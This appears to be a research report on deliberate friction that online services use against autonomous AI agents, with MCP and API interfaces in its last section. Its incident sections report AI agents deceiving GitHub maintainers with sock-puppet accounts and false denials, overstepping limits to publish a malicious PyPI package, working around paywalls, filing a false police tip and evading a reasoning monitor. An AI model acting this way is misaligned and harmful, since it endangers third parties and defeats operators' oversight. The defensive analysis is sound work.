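# Deliberate friction against autonomous AI agents on the public internet

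## What is deliberate friction, and which agents is it meant to stop?

Deliberate friction is a fee, task, delay or proof that an online service requires to make automated use harder, slower or easier to trace. Examples include the picture puzzle on a sign-up page and the cap on how many messages a new account can send in an hour. Website operators have long used such measures against spammers and scrapers (programs that copy sites in bulk). They now have to decide what to do about AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks over many steps by calling tools, such as a browser, a command line or an online service.

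Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) distinguish agents from chatbots and traditional software in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*. Unlike a chatbot, which deals only with its user, an agent acts directly on the outside world, for instance on a flight-booking site. It can also work from vague instructions, whereas traditional software needs exact ones. Tang and Saadé (2026) add in *AI Agents & Agency in the Internet Ecosystem* that nobody can list beforehand everything an agent might do, because it picks its tools and intermediate steps as it goes.

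### One upload, step by step

Take a single task: registering an account at a software registry (a public library from which programmers download code) and publishing a file there.

Everything in this task happens through requests. The RFC Editor's *HTTP Semantics*, the standard for web traffic, describes how a client sends a request, the server interprets it and responds, and the client uses the response to determine its next step. A person's browser handles these exchanges in the background. An agent can also use a browser, or it can write the requests itself.

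Each request comes from an IP address, the number the network uses to send back the answer. An address identifies a connection, not a person, since a whole office may share one and a customer of a cloud company can rent many. Most requests also carry a user-agent string, a line of text in which the client names itself, for example as a version of Chrome. (The term is older than AI agents and unrelated to them.) The client can write anything in this line, so API Evangelist, a reference site for developers, warns servers against basing access control on it. According to tianpan.co's *Your Agent Is Someone Else's Bot Problem*, a practitioner's blog post, an agent that identifies itself truthfully often gets blocked because it matches a list of known bots.

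To register, the client submits an email address and a password. After login, the server recognises the client's later requests by a token attached to them. To publish from a program, the account holder usually creates an API key. An API (application programming interface) is a documented set of requests through which one program uses another, and the key is a secret string that ties each request to an account or project. Anyone who holds the key can use it. Tang and Saadé point out that an agent may log in once and then carry out thousands of actions, so even a careful check at login gives the registry little information about later uploads.

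### How human slowness kept the numbers down

None of these steps would stop a determined person, but for a long time they didn't have to, because filling in forms is tedious and writing something worth submitting takes even longer. The effort of writing a story used to limit how many submissions a magazine received. Schneier on Security's *AI-Generated Text and the Detection Arms Race* (2026) gives the example of the science fiction magazine *Clarkesworld*, which stopped taking submissions in 2023 because so many people were sending in machine-written stories.

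The broadest evidence comes from Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026), in *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*. They started from 2,288 candidate services in 12 countries and kept 84 cases in which officials or a reputable outside source attributed a change in demand to AI. Some German social courts, for instance, largely blame AI-generated claims for a 55% rise in their caseload in 2025, and have received some letters of more than 4,000 pages. Schmitz and colleagues conclude that resilience in the worst-hit services had rested on "friction rather than design". The cases can't show how much of each surge AI caused, and a few of the volume series start rising before ChatGPT came out. The pattern is more worrying because in 87% of the cases AI only wrote the text, and people still did the rest by hand. Those services came under strain when AI took over just one part of the human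 labour, and an agent that also registers, logs in and submits would remove most of what is left.

Automation is older than AI agents. The Integrity Institute's *humans only*, a guide to platform design, notes that one malicious person with basic coding knowledge can create accounts faster than a platform can stop them. AI agents let people who can't code do the same.

A lot of friction is still accidental. In *RADAR*, a World Bank study of 166 countries, Jordan, Peixoto and Ramos-Maqueda (2026) found that AI systems scored better at describing public services than at reaching them in every country. Unstable links and pages that render only in the browser can stop an agent even though nobody intended them to. Bot controls can also stop agents, and some exist for good reason, so Jordan and colleagues measured whether an agent could get through without judging whether it should. A government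 that repairs its broken links therefore has to decide, perhaps for the first time, which obstacles to keep.

### Four kinds of automated visitor

The answer depends on who is behind the request. When an agent asks to publish a file, there are four possibilities.

| Visitor | What the agent is doing | Who answers for it |
|---|---|---|
| Authorised agent | A task its user set, within the limits the user allowed | The user or the operator |
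| Agent directed by a malicious person | A harmful task that someone set on purpose | That person, if anyone can find them |
| Runaway agent | The task its operator set, but beyond the scope or volume the operator authorised | The operator, who may not know |
| Rogue agent | Anything at all, outside the control of any responsible person or organisation | Nobody |

A developer might authorise an agent to publish a new version of their own package, but the site's owner may still not want the agent there. In *Permission Manifests for Web Agents*, Marro, Chan and colleagues (2026) sort agents by whether they follow a site's rules. They suspect that many agents would comply if sites had a simple way of stating those rules. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) similarly argues that sites should not shut out agents indiscriminately but may restrict them where there is demonstrated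 harm, and that an agent that enters under false credentials has no right to be there.

An agent with a malicious director may be working exactly as instructed. At the registry, such an agent would be uploading malware. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) cites a suspected Chinese state-sponsored group that used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to run an espionage campaign against roughly thirty targets.

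An agent can run out of control without anyone intending harm. Chocron and colleagues describe a misconfigured price-monitoring agent that overwhelms the API of another company, which doesn't know whose traffic it is. Runaway agents can also do much worse than send too much traffic. AISI's *Incident Report*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, describes an agent that invented fake identities in July 2026 to push malicious code into a real software project, when its goal was to solve a test exercise.

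The rogue agent is the extreme case. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) reserves "loss of control" for scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible, and experts disagree widely about how likely such scenarios are. A rogue agent as the table defines it could be smaller in scale, such as one program on a rented server that the last person responsible for it can no longer stop.

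People draw the line between runaway and rogue in different places. As an example of the "rogue or misaligned" concern, Chocron and colleagues mention the OpenAI agent that broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in 2026. By the table's definitions, it fits better as a runaway, because it came out of an evaluation that OpenAI was running. The word "rogue" also has critics. The neuroscientist Anil Seth told Fortune (2026) that such human-sounding terms make the problem of control harder, and according to the article, they also allow responsibility to shift away from the companies that build the systems. That warning is fair. In the table, "rogue" means that an agent has no controller and implies nothing about its motive.

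### Why a single request seldom settles it

All four visitors can send the registry the same well-formed request to publish, from a cloud company's address, with a valid key and a client name of the sender's choosing. *Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026) argues that many operators turn away everything that doesn't look human because the web has no built-in way to distinguish a personal assistant from a bulk crawler or a malicious bot. Marro and colleagues list the usual tools: flat refusals, CAPTCHAs (automatic tests meant to be easy for people and hard for software) and aggressive rate limits, which cap how many requests one identity may make in a given time.

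There is evidence that software can at least recognise agents as agents. Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Agent Are You?*, recorded how six well-known systems open encrypted connections, assemble requests and behave inside a browser. A simple classifier trained on those traces told the systems apart from one another, from people and from older crawlers with 100% accuracy. This is a strong result, but only for identifying software. A careful developer and a thief can use the same agent software, and a runaway agent still uses the same software after it leaves its scope, so the traffic doesn't show whether anyone authorised a particular upload.

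Watching for longer helps somewhat. Lee and Elmore of Cloudflare, which filters traffic for many websites, report in *Unveiling good and bad behaviors on the Agentic Internet* that suspicious behaviour often begins partway through a visit, and that a single visit may pass from a person to an agent and back. They are promoting a product that monitors whole sessions, but the observation is plausible because people now start shopping themselves and then hand the checkout to an assistant.

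Even a full record of the visit wouldn't reveal who is responsible. Chocron and colleagues explain that the service has the accounts, addresses and traffic, while the company hosting the language model has logs showing which customer's session produced the action, and neither can easily match its records to the other's. Hugging Face detected and contained the intruding agent before it knew that the agent was OpenAI's.

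### What friction can do

An operator often can't tell different kinds of visitors apart, so it has to choose measures partly by how they affect each kind. Friction can have four effects.

Deliberate friction can block a request, causing it to fail. In one case collected by Schmitz and colleagues, Japanese authorities blocked submissions to a public consultation by IP address. How well blocking works depends on the rule used to pick targets, and filtering by IP address is crude. A person or authorised agent blocked by mistake is a false positive.

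Deliberate friction can leave an action available but make each use require money, computing or effort. In *Throttling Web Agents Using Reasoning Gates*, Kumar, Roh and colleagues (2025) propose reasoning puzzles that force an agent to generate a lot of text, at its operator's expense, before a page opens. The site can adjust the price. At one cent per upload, a developer publishing one file would never notice the charge, while a spammer publishing a million would owe $10,000. The charge won't stop an agent that needs only one account for a valuable purpose, because its operator will pay the cent too.

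Friction can also slow agents down, through a rate limit, a queue or a waiting period before a new software package goes live. Delay limits how much damage an agent can do per hour and gives people time to notice it, but that time helps little if nobody is monitoring. A per-account limit is also vulnerable to a Sybil attack, in which one party evades the limit by using many identities.

Finally, friction can leave evidence. A service might ask for a payment card, a verified phone number, or a cryptographic signature on each request, as in the draft standard Web Bot Auth. Chan and colleagues compare linking an agent to a legal identity with putting a licence plate on a car, which lets the authorities find the driver without making the name public. Evidence may deter a malicious person who fears being found, and it can identify someone to contact about a runaway agent. A rogue agent has no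 such contact, but the trail might still lead to a hosting account that somebody can close.

Many measures combine these effects. A card payment costs money, takes time and leaves a name.

### What friction is not

A security fix removes a flaw. If a bug lets any account overwrite anyone else's package, the fix makes that impossible for everyone, and honest users lose nothing. Friction applies to things the registry wants people to do, like registering and publishing, where the harm comes from the volume or from who is doing it. It therefore nearly always inconveniences legitimate users. It also can't replace a security fix, because a puzzle placed in front of the bug delays an attacker only until the puzzle is solved.

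Friction also differs from safeguards inside the model, meaning the training, instructions and filters by which a developer tries to keep an agent within bounds. In Chan and colleagues' comparison with road safety, those correspond to driver training, and measures outside the agent correspond to traffic lights and speed cameras. Bouke (2026), in *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents*, writes the relationship as a product:

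*e* = *a* × *b*

Here *a* is the probability that the agent makes an out-of-scope attempt at a given step, *b* is the probability that the attempt succeeds in the agent's surroundings, and *e* is the resulting probability of an out-of-scope effect. If *a* is 10% and *b* is 50%, then *e* is 5%, and halving either factor lowers *e* to 2.5%. Developers mostly influence *a*. The registry can't retrain anyone's model, so it has to lower *b* or limit how many attempts an agent gets.

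In 20 of the 22 incident reports that Bouke audited, the agent's surroundings allowed an out-of-scope effect. That share probably overstates how often this happens, because attempts that fail completely are less likely to end up in an incident report. Bouke also cautions that what an agent attempts is not independent of what its surroundings allow, since its next attempt depends partly on what has just blocked it. A barrier at one registry may therefore stop an agent, or it may lead a persistent one to look for another route.

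### The question

Meanwhile, many services are deliberately removing obstacles for agents. They open APIs, publish machine-readable site files and adopt the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open protocol that lets a service describe its functions to an agent and lets the agent call them. This helps the developer whose agent publishes a package. Does it also make access easier for malicious, runaway and rogue agents, or would they have managed just as well with ordinary web pages?

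If services should put some friction back, they need the kinds that reduce abuse the most without placing more of a burden on the service and its users than they can bear. Stopping abuse is not enough by itself, because *Predictive Response Optimization* (2025), a study of abuse on social networks, notes that a platform could eliminate all abuse by blocking all its users. In the cases that Schmitz and colleagues studied, governments added friction 14 times out of 84. Friction is quick to deploy and has worked in earlier surges, but it falls hardest on people who are poor or less comfortable with computers, some of whom may be using an agent because the old forms were too difficult.

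## What do runaway agents need from online services, and what has stopped them so far?

An agent that operates on its own has to get accounts, money, computing power and persistence from other people. Accounts let it publish, send messages and rent things. Money buys whatever isn't free, which may include the phone number a service requires to open an account. The agent needs computing power to run its own program. It also needs expensive hardware to run the language model, unless a company supplies the model as a service. Persistence means staying in operation after a program crashes, a bill falls due or somebody switches off the server.

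A runaway agent starts out with most of the four things it needs. It runs on its operator's computers and budget until the operator notices. It usually lacks accounts at services that its operator never meant it to use. A rogue agent has nobody paying its bills, so it has to find all four for itself. An agent that can break into other people's systems needs no account there. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face, in an incident investigated by the evaluation group METR (2026), are an example.

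### What models could do in 2025

Sid Black, Asa Cooper Stickland and colleagues at AISI tested for these abilities in RepliBench, a set of evaluations from April 2025. They broke self-replication into four parts: obtaining resources, stealing the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), installing copies on new computers, and keeping those copies running for a long time. They divided these parts into 86 tasks in 20 families and gave the tasks to five of the leading models of the time.

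Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best, with a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries on 15 of the 20 task families, and on the hardest version of 9 families. The models could rent cloud servers, write programs that spread themselves and steal model weights from lightly protected systems. They struggled to set up lasting deployments and to pass know-your-customer (KYC) checks, in which a company verifies a customer's legal identity before serving them.

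The KYC failure mattered because an agent has to complete every step to copy itself. If it has an 80% chance at each of four independent steps, it completes all four 41% of the time. If one of those chances drops to 5%, it completes all four less than 3% of the time. One strong barrier can make up for several weak ones, as long as the agent can't get around it.

These scores are out of date, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet is far behind current models. The newer evidence comes mostly from accidents. In the summer of 2026 two organisations disclosed that agents under test had registered accounts on real services, with no human help, and used them for attacks. These accidents provide quite a lot of evidence about accounts and money, but little about computing power, which the testers supplied. They provide none about whether current models would still fail a KYC check, because neither of the services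 involved asks for identity documents at sign-up.

### The code change on GitHub

The first of the two cases happened at AISI itself. Its staff were comparing two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. In 122 runs across seven models, an agent had to solve a hacking challenge, such as finding a protected piece of data. AISI had given the agents internet access so they could download tools, and had switched off the filters that developers normally use to block hacking.

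In 10 of the 122 runs, between 25 and 28 July 2026, agents took 19 actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that these occurred in nine of the model's 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs.

In the most serious run, an agent searched GitHub, the site where most open-source programmers share their code, found a project that it apparently mistook for part of the test, and tried to get malicious code into it. Anyone with a GitHub account can propose a change to a public project, but only the project's maintainers can accept it. The agent created an account, proposed its change, and then focused on persuading the maintainers to accept it.

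The programmer Willison (2026) quotes AISI's technical report on how the agent did this and describes a diagram of the episode, which covers 34.5 hours. The agent opened a second account that posed as an independent reviewer. In its written reasoning, it planned to post the second account's comment a few minutes after its own so that the two wouldn't look coordinated. When another GitHub user flagged the change as malicious, the agent denied it. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, it then swapped in a new variant of the malicious code while claiming to have fixed an accidental mistake.

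| What the agents tried | What stood in the way | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
| Getting malicious code into a public project | A maintainer's approval | The maintainer refused |
| Emailing the maintainers under invented names and sending files | The recipients' own judgement | The attempts failed |
| Hiding instructions for other people's AI coding tools in a bug report | The caution of a GitHub user | The user, who was suspicious, tested the malicious code in an isolated environment, to which the agent briefly had access |
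| Leaving accounts and instructions for other agents in the same test | Nothing | Later agents found and used them, until AISI stopped all the runs |

A person refused the agent. The sign-up page hadn't stopped it, and neither had the fact that one party was running two accounts. AISI admits that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance, with no technical barrier that would reliably stop a more capable agent. A maintainer may be able to scrutinize one suspicious proposal, but it is much less clear that the same person could do so with fifty a day.

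In the last row of the table, one agent left public messages on GitHub offering to work with others on the same challenge, with instructions for reusing the accounts it had set up. Later agents therefore didn't have to sign up themselves. A registration check obstructs agents only once per account, however many agents then share it. Capping what each account may do would work well against this sharing, which is the reverse of a Sybil attack. The sharing also means that the runs weren't independent, so nine out of 43 is a poor estimate of how often Mythos 5 would behave this way from a clean start.

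GitHub had one technical barrier that helped stop the agent, but only indirectly. It restricted some kinds of network access, and the agent got around some of those restrictions by connecting through Tor, an anonymity network that hides where traffic comes from. On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through Tor. Staff looked at what the agent was doing, found the malicious proposal, and within about an hour had ended every run and isolated the machines.

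Without the restriction, the agent would have had less reason to use Tor, and its visits to GitHub might have looked like any programmer's. Friction helped by pushing the agent into conspicuous behavior, but this depended on the agent running on machines whose owner was watching outgoing traffic, and the alarm went off at AISI rather than at GitHub. If the agent had been running on a rented server with nobody responsible for it, using Tor would probably have helped it. Even at AISI, the alert came three days after the first unsanctioned actions. It came from general security monitoring, because AISI had no system for watching the test as it ran.

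The report to GitHub and GitHub's response both came after the agents had stopped. AISI reported the activity, and GitHub confirmed a breach of its terms of service, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). The law firm Lowenstein Sandler adds that GitHub suspended the account the agent had created.

AISI did not anticipate the extent or severity of what happened, but Willison found it "entirely unsurprising" that models with their filters off and an open connection attacked real targets. The set-up made trouble more likely, because nobody had told the agents to leave real people alone, and in a number of runs a faulty prompt led the agent to conclude that the challenge had no solution within bounds. But the set-up can't be the whole explanation, because in some runs the agent had everything it needed to solve the task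 as intended and went out of bounds anyway. Ciaran Martin, who founded the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, said in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* that this incident and the others that summer had different causes, but that in all of them nobody was monitoring the agents.

### The chain of barriers at PyPI

The second case is the best record so far of an agent working its way through ordinary sign-up friction. It appears in Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) and in a much longer reassessment dated 9 September.

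Mythos 5 was again the model in a test built by an outside firm, Irregular, where its task was to break into a fictional company's systems. According to the prompt, the model had no internet access, but it did have access because of a misconfiguration that neither company knew about. Early in the run, the agent found a document with instructions for the fictional company's staff to install a package from PyPI, the public registry from which most Python programmers get their software. No package of that name existed. If the agent published a malicious package under that name, the target's computers would install it automatically.

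To publish, it needed a PyPI account, and one requirement led to another.

| Link in the chain | What the agent needed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| An account at PyPI | An email address that PyPI would accept | Held up the agent for a long time |
| An email address | A phone number | Held |
| A free phone number | A service offering one | Held: the agent found none that worked |
| A paid phone number | Money | Held: it tried credentials for payment services and looked for cryptocurrency, and got nothing |
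| An email address from a free, disposable provider | A provider that PyPI had not blocked | Failed: the agent found one and registered |

PyPI's sign-up page also had bot protection, which did not prevent the registration either.

The links that stopped the agent required a phone or money, which it did not have and could not produce by writing text or code. This is encouraging for anyone who runs a service, but the owner of a shopping or office assistant may well have given it a payment card, which the agent in this test lacked. A runaway agent with its owner's card could have bought the phone number needed at the fourth link and continued.

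The chain broke at the email address because the agent didn't need any particular provider. It needed only one that asked for nothing and that PyPI's list had missed. With alternatives like these, the arithmetic from RepliBench turns around. If each provider independently turns an agent away with probability *q*, the chance that at least one of *n* providers lets it in is

1 − *qⁿ*

If *q* is 90%, an agent that tries one provider gets an account 10% of the time, and an agent that tries twenty gets one 88% of the time. Real providers aren't independent, and nobody knows the true value of *q*. Still, a registry that asks only for a working email address is about as well protected as the least strict provider it accepts. A registry could avoid this problem by asking for a phone number itself, but that would create others, such as putting off honest programmers who don't want to share theirs.

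The barriers did make the attack much more work for the agent. Anthropic numbers the agent's actions from 0 to 1,881. The agent settled on the plan between actions 60 and 69, tried email providers until about action 300, looked for phone numbers and briefly for money until about 560, and published the package at around action 1,400. The attack therefore came some 1,300 actions after the decision, a gap of about 70% of the run. A person doing this by hand for a prize in an exercise would very likely have given up, but the agent went on to the next option each time. Nobody was monitoring the run, so nobody used the delay to stop it. Anthropic found the run only when it began going through old transcripts on 23 July, after OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face attack.

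The package was public for roughly an hour. In that time, 15 computers belonging to outside organisations downloaded and ran it. None belonged to the intended target, which was fictional. Anthropic now believes that all 15 belonged to security companies, which install new packages in isolated environments to check them for malware. One company's scanner leaked its access credentials during one of these checks, and the agent used them to get into that company's live database.

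PyPI's own security systems then removed the package automatically. This was the only technical defence on the service's side that worked against the attack itself, and it came after the damage was done. If PyPI had held the first package from any new account for a few hours, ordinary users would have been safe from it, provided the automatic checks work as well on a package that is still waiting. But the delay might not have protected the actual victim, a security company, because such companies would presumably want to inspect packages in the queue.

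Removal didn't end the attempt either. The agent started preparing another malicious package, and the run stopped only because the session timed out.

### Why the warning signs didn't put the agent off

A barrier can also work by giving an agent evidence that it has left the exercise. For example, there is no reason for a fictional company's test network to require a phone number. The agent noticed this kind of evidence once, at action 81, when it wrote that the bot protection on PyPI's sign-up page "smells like the REAL internet". One action later it reasoned that uploading to the real PyPI would be a real attack and not acceptable, but then concluded that the internet around it was probably simulated. It never seriously reconsidered that conclusion.

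In July Anthropic largely took this reasoning at face value and described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than a model failure. By September it had changed its mind. Its researchers showed each result of the agent's actions to a separate copy of Mythos 5, without the rest of the run, and those copies judged 79% of the results to come from real systems. During the run itself, the agent had clearly recognised about 1% as signs of the real internet. The model could evidently recognise real systems, and Anthropic now calls what happened biased reasoning combined with recklessness.

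The researchers also restarted the run from points before the attack and changed what the agent saw. When they added evidence that the network was real at the point where the agent was about to commit to the malicious package, the share of restarts in which it said the network was real rose from about 11% to 88%. It still went ahead in roughly 45% of restarts, about as often as before. When one explicit line stated that the machine at the other end was live on the public internet and not a replica, the agent never tried to upload by the original route, although in 22% of restarts it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

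This suggests that service operators might turn some runaway agents around with a simple notice stating outright that the website is real. An obstacle that only implies this won't do much. The effect of a notice may wear off quickly, though. When the researchers inserted a message telling the agent to touch only the systems named in its task, the agent stopped 90% of the time if the message was the last thing it had read, but 40% of the time if three turns had passed since. A notice at the upload button would therefore do more than one on the front page. Website notices may also be less effective than the researchers' message, which came from the user's side of the conversation. There is good reason for models to give less weight to instructions on web pages, since attackers put instructions there too.

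Mythos 5 is not the only model that behaves this way, though it does look unusually bad. In Anthropic's simulated version of the incident, it was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. The newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 were willing about 30% of the time, which is still a lot. AISI's own follow-up, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), reports similar results in models from other developers. In AISI's simulations, Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people.

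The models in Anthropic's version acted harmfully only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated, which is a weakness of replications like these. Järviniemi and colleagues think evaluators should still count such behaviour as evidence of a problem, because the reasons the models gave were so often invalid. That seems correct, since an agent that reaches the right answer by bad reasoning in a simulation can use the same reasoning on the real internet, as Mythos 5 did, though the 30% figure may not carry over.

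### How unusual were these conditions?

The known cases of Claude breaking into real systems during hacking tests were very unusual in several ways. Anthropic knows of seven such runs, including those from a fourth incident it found in August. All seven were exercises from the same outside firm. In the prompts, Claude was given a target to attack, told there was no internet access, and given no limits on where to look. A later search of about 481 million transcripts, most of them unrelated to hacking tests, found no other case as serious.

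The usual safeguards were also off. Anthropic estimates that the filters on Claude Fable 5, a model it sells to the public, would have blocked the three incidents it studied closely. A monitor that read the model's reasoning would have missed the PyPI run, because the model's mistaken reasoning that the internet was simulated also misled the monitor.

Some of the agents had also run out of legitimate things to do. In one incident, an internal research model was making progress on its task until the test system automatically shut down the target 24 hours in. The model searched for the missing target, scanning roughly 9,000 addresses, and broke into an unrelated company. When the researchers restarted that run and told the model it could end the task if the environment had failed, it quit every time within four turns of finding the target gone. SecurityWeek reports that the model in the fourth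 incident repeatedly tried to abandon its task after finding its target unreachable. Operators are responsible for giving agents a way to stop, which takes far less effort than any defense a website could build.

Only the PyPI run depended on signing up for something. In the other incidents, the models got in through weak passwords, exposed pages and similar flaws, which sign-up friction does not address. The victims did not raise the alarm either. By the time of the July disclosure, Anthropic had been able to reach two of the three organisations it covered, and neither had noticed anything.

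The two best-documented cases of agents facing sign-up barriers are both hacking tests of the same model, run without its normal filters. They show that an agent can get accounts for itself and how it does so, but not how often agents in ordinary use would try.

### Barriers in everyday tasks

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October 2026, covers cases closer to ordinary use. The company considers them much less severe than the break-ins, with minimal effect on the world. Some involved websites of US federal, state and local government agencies. A summary on the Korean developer forum PyTorchKR (2026) notes that the cases described in detail arose in tasks unrelated to attacks, such as searching the web, analysing scientific data and filling in forms.

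The company sorts them into four categories:

- Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server.
- Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have.
- Claude worked around a restriction to reach data behind a token or a fee.
- Claude used URL shortening services, which replace a long web address with a short one, to get around limits in the tool it was using to fetch pages.

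Only the third category is a clear failure of deliberate friction at a service. The data required payment or an access token, and the agent got it without either. Anthropic withholds the details to avoid exposing weaknesses in the systems involved, so it is impossible to tell whether the restriction was serious or a formality. The first category calls for a security fix. In the fourth, the limit was in the agent's own tool, so the operator's barrier failed, and the website's owners may never have known about it.

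Most of the cases fit one pattern, in which Claude could not finish a task as given and worked around the limit when it should have stopped. Anthropic calls this persistence, a different sense of the word from an agent's ability to keep itself running. The PyPI agent showed the same habit when it tried one email provider after another. Users want this habit in an agent when the obstacle is a broken link or a badly designed form. To an agent, a page that won't load and a page that charges a fee can look like the same kind of problem unless the service makes the difference clear.

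According to PyTorchKR's summary, Anthropic thinks that clearer instructions about targets, permitted actions and network limits might have prevented some of the failures, but concedes that users set vague tasks every day. It has switched off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its security and monitoring are adequate. This protects other people's websites from Anthropic's tests but doesn't change customers' agents.

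One case in the second category involved no barrier. Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, sent a police department a false tip about a homicide, writing that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description in the area". IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reports that the model left the name and contact fields empty and the form went through. Requiring a name and a verified phone number might have stopped the submission, but it would also have stopped witnesses who are willing to talk to the police only anonymously.

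## Do agent-friendly interfaces make things easier for unwanted agents?

The false police tip was submitted through a web form made for people. Many companies are now adding a separate interface made for software. To see what this changes, suppose someone asks an agent to book a table for four at a restaurant at 7 pm on Friday.

If the restaurant has only a web page, the agent has to find the booking form in the page's code or in a screenshot, pick a date from a calendar designed for a mouse, press the button that looks right and check that the booking went through. The language model has to work out each of these actions separately. Its operator usually pays by the token, a piece of text about as long as a short word. (These have nothing to do with the access tokens that a server issues at login.)

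### The same booking through each interface

An open API gives the agent a documented request for each step. A machine-readable description, often in the OpenAPI format, lists the requests, the fields each one takes and the possible responses. To book a restaurant table, the agent reads the description, requests a list of tables free on Friday, and sends a second request with the time and number of guests. "Open" means that the documentation is public, though the restaurant may still require an API key.

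MCP puts functions like these into a standard form, so that agent software written once can use any MCP server. The booking takes three steps:

1. The agent's software contacts the server. The two used to have to open a session first, but the Model Context Protocol (2026) project abolished sessions in its July release. Each request now stands alone, and asking about the server's capabilities beforehand is optional.
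2. The software sends a `tools/list` request. The server returns the name of each function, a description in plain language and the fields it needs. The language model reads these and picks one.
3. The software sends a `tools/call` request with the function's name and the details of the booking.

Without some technical fields, the last request looks like this:

```json
{
  "method": "tools/call",
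  "params": {
    "name": "book_table",
    "arguments": { "date": "2026-12-11", "time": "19:00", "guests": 4 }
  }
}
```

The server returns a booking number, which the agent must include in any later request to change the booking. If the restaurant requires a deposit, the server can return a request for confirmation, and the agent's software repeats the call with the answer attached.

The restaurant decides whether the agent has to log in. The Model Context Protocol's current rules, *Authorization* (2026), make authorisation optional. A web server that supports it should use OAuth, a standard that lets a person grant a program limited access to an account without sharing the password. The agent's first request then fails with an error that shows where to apply for access and may list the permissions, or scopes, that the agent needs. The person logs in and approves the access in a browser.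 The agent receives an access token, which it must attach to every later request, and the server must reject tokens meant for any other server.

The Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) requires every server to control access and limit the rate of calls. But it also includes advice for servers that don't authenticate anyone, so a server can evidently meet the access requirement with very little control.

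The third interface, llms.txt, is a plain text file at a fixed address on a site that lists the pages worth reading, with a short description of each. In the Cloudflare post *Introducing the Agent Readiness score. Is your site agent-ready?*, Jesus and Morrison compare it to a sitemap written for a language model. The restaurant's file would point to the menu, the opening hours and the booking instructions, but an agent couldn't book a table through it.

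An agent can use discovery files to find out what else a site offers. An API Catalog lists the site's APIs with links to their descriptions. An MCP Server Card, which is still a draft, lists an MCP server's address and functions and shows whether it requires a login. The agent could therefore learn about `book_table` before contacting the server. Another proposed file, agent-permissions.json, would list what agents may do on the site.

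### How many sites have them

Discovery files are still very rare. Jesus and Morrison report that Cloudflare scanned the 200,000 most visited domains, leaving out ad servers and other sites that agents have no reason to visit, and found MCP Server Cards and API Catalogs on fewer than 15 sites together. In the same scan, 78% of sites had a robots.txt file, the old way of telling crawlers which pages to avoid, and 3.9% would serve a plain-text version of a page on request. The scan doesn't check for llms.txt by default, and the post gives no adoption figure for it.

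MCP has spread much further. The project reports nearly half a billion monthly downloads of its main software kits. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports over 400 million, four times as many as at the start of the year. Downloads overstate use, because automated build systems fetch the same package repeatedly. Anthropic also lists more than 950 MCP servers in Claude's directory. At honeycomb.io, a software-monitoring company, agents now make nearly 20% of the interactive queries.

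Nobody has a reliable count of public MCP servers. *Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) cites a scan that found more than 21,000 public MCP endpoints by May 2026. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) confirmed that 7,973 of 28,715 candidate servers were live. Padilla's own searches in July confirmed only 640, and 41.6% of the servers found in one run were gone three days later. The methods differ too much for these numbers to show a trend, but many public MCP servers are short-lived experiments.

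### The argument in four premises

The worry that all this helps unwanted agents depends on four premises:

1. Structured access raises an agent's success rate or lowers its costs.
2. Unwanted agents get this gain too.
3. They don't already have an equally good route.
4. The interface adds no control that offsets the gain.

The argument needs all four premises. If the third is false, closing the interface would inconvenience authorised agents and change little for unauthorised ones. If the fourth is false, opening an interface might even make a service safer.

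### Does structured access raise success or lower cost?

The experiment closest to the restaurant booking is a shopping test. In *MCP vs RAG vs NLWeb vs HTML*, Steiner, Peeters and Bizer (2025) built four simulated shops with 4,421 product offers and gave agents 91 tasks, such as finding the cheapest offer for a part or completing a checkout. Some agents used the shops' web pages and others used their MCP servers, and both groups ran on the same four language models. Agents using the web pages got 57% of the tasks exactly right, and each task cost $0.52 and took 291 seconds on average. Agents using MCP got 62% exactly right, at an average of $0.27 and 62 seconds per task.

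The gain was largest for filling a cart and checking out, the task most like a booking, where the average score, which gives credit for partial success, rose from 0.77 to 0.92 out of 1. Agents using MCP did slightly worse on vague requests than agents using the web pages. The MCP servers also searched by meaning, while the web pages used ordinary text search, so some of the difference may come from the search engine.

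Newer models do better in a browser. Bechard, Marquez Ayala and colleagues (2026), in *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation*, ran 729 office tasks on test copies of three business platforms, using four models from early 2026. One agent operated the platform in a browser, one wrote its own API requests from a command line, and one used an MCP server that outside programmers had already published. The researchers work for ServiceNow, which makes one of the three platforms. Their results show the share of tasks completed and the average cost per task:

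| Model | Browser | API from a command line | Published MCP server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.2%, $3.29 | 72.7%, $0.56 | 32.9%, $0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 79.9%, $3.97 | 78.7%, $1.22 | 39.2%, $0.58 |
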